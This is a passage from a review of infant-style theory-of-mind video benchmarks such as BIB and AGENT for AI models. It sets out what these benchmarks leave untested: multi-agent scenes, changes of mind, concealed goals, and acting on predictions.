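A score on one of these eight abilities should therefore not be treated as a measurement of the ability itself. For example, infants showed no sign of tying preferences to particular agents in BIB, but this may be because of how BIB introduced its new agent. A network's failure on a single task could just as easily depend on a design detail.

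### What remains untested

#### Current models on the infant-style tasks

In 2024, Li and colleagues compared the published results of six models on BIB, and Bortoletto and colleagues added IRENE the same year. None of these is a general-purpose multimodal model. No results for such a model on BIB, AGENT or the tasks by Li and colleagues seem to have appeared since, though some may exist that are hard to find.

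Recent benchmarks that compare current models with young children mostly concern other abilities. *BabyVision* (2026) has 388 questions about early visual skills, such as tracking and telling similar things apart. *BabyVLM-V2* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adapts measures from the NIH Baby Toolbox into ten tasks on spatial reasoning, memory and vocabulary. Treger and Ullman's test is the closest to BIB, but its actors are recognizable and it covers only two of the abilities in the table.

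There is no obvious technical obstacle to running BIB on a current model. Li and colleagues gave their transformer at most 20 frames from each video. At that rate, eight familiarization videos and two endings come to 200 frames. Guo and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra up to 500. A researcher could ask the model which ending is more surprising, as Garrido and colleagues did with physics videos.

Without such results, people may mistake the failures of small networks trained between 2021 and 2024 for evidence of what AI can do now, or a high score on written tests for evidence that a model can infer goals from behaviour. The stories in those tests already describe the behaviour as searching, hiding or reaching, whereas in BIB a model has to work that out from a shape's movement.

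Written tests could also inflate scores because, as Sarıtaş and colleagues warn, models may benefit from test items in their training data or from shortcuts. They also describe the psychologist Michal Kosinski's argument that either the standard tests are valid and models that pass them have theory of mind, or the tests need rethinking. Tomer Ullman, who showed that small changes to the stories could mislead GPT-3.5, rejects this choice, arguing that one can accept the tests as valid and still be sceptical of a model that passes them. Infant-style videos would provide a different kind of evidence, since merely having learned how such stories usually end would not help a model with them.

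#### Several agents at once

AGENT shows one agent per trial, and even BIB's multi-agent task shows its agents one after the other. Li and colleagues note that earlier benchmarks typically had this limit. In 2021, IBM Research said that later work on AGENT would aim to include scenes where several agents help or hinder one another. The tasks by Li and colleagues are the only ones in the table where agents affect each other, and the published results on those tasks come from one network.

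The contests that Ying, Huang and colleagues animated show why success with one agent may not carry over to two. An observer can usually predict a lone agent's path from its goal and the walls, but when two agents pull on the same object, the object's movement depends on both of them.

A high score on BIB's efficiency task doesn't show that a model could predict how two people will pass each other in a narrow corridor. Each person's best path depends on what the other does, and no scene in BIB or AGENT has this property. Scenes with a lone agent also can't test whether a model distinguishes wanting something for oneself from wanting someone else to have it.

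#### Mistakes, changes of mind and hidden intentions

The agents in these videos are more predictable than people. Their preferences stay fixed, and they rarely do anything by accident. BIB includes agents that make needless detours, and the false-belief task by Li and colleagues includes an agent that looks in the wrong place. But none of the tests in the table has an agent that drops something by mistake, switches goals partway through, or tries to hide its goal.

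Psychologists already have experiments that benchmark designers could adapt. Sarıtaş and colleagues list tasks in which children complete an action that someone else tried and failed to do, or distinguish an accident from a deliberate act. Other tasks test whether children understand that people can have conflicting desires, or why someone might act against a stated desire.

These omissions matter partly because the benchmarks score which of two outcomes is more surprising under a model, not how much more surprising it is. Suppose an agent has gone to the heart eight times. One model gives a 51 percent probability that it will do so again, and another gives 99.9 percent. Going to the other object is more surprising under both models, so both pass. Yet they would behave very differently as assistants to someone who usually orders coffee but today would like tea. A perfect score on the preference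 task does not show that a model assigns a sensible probability to a change of mind.

Goals are harder to infer when an agent conceals them. A thief who wants to look like an ordinary customer will choose a path that is sensible for an ordinary customer, so inverse planning could easily infer the wrong goal. None of the tasks in the table measures the ability to detect such concealment, so a security system could use a model that passes them all and still be easy to deceive in this way.

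#### Acting on a prediction

BIB, AGENT and the tasks by Li and colleagues test only prediction. The model has to detect surprising endings but never has to act on them. DARPA's plan also included a level for problem solving, and Moore and colleagues were designing interactive tasks to go with their videos. In their interactive test of permanence, the AI system sees a reward disappear behind one of two identical screens and has to move to the correct side of the room to get it.

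It is useful to test the same concept through both surprise and action, because children can succeed at one and fail at the other. Infants look longer when a falling object seems to pass through a barrier. Yet when two-year-olds have to reach for a falling object, they ignore a barrier in its path and reach for where it would have landed without the barrier. If AI systems show the same split, a good surprise score will not predict what a robot does.

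Researchers have built tests in which a model acts among other agents. The table by Sarıtaş and colleagues includes several collaborative tasks, such as SymmToM and MindCraft, and in MindHelper the model decides when to help. But there is no pair of agent tests that uses the same scenes, one for prediction and one for action. Without such a pair, we can't tell from a low score on MindHelper whether a model misunderstood the person or understood and then did the wrong thing. Similarly, a model that passes BIB's key-and-barrier task might not fetch the key for somebody who needed it.
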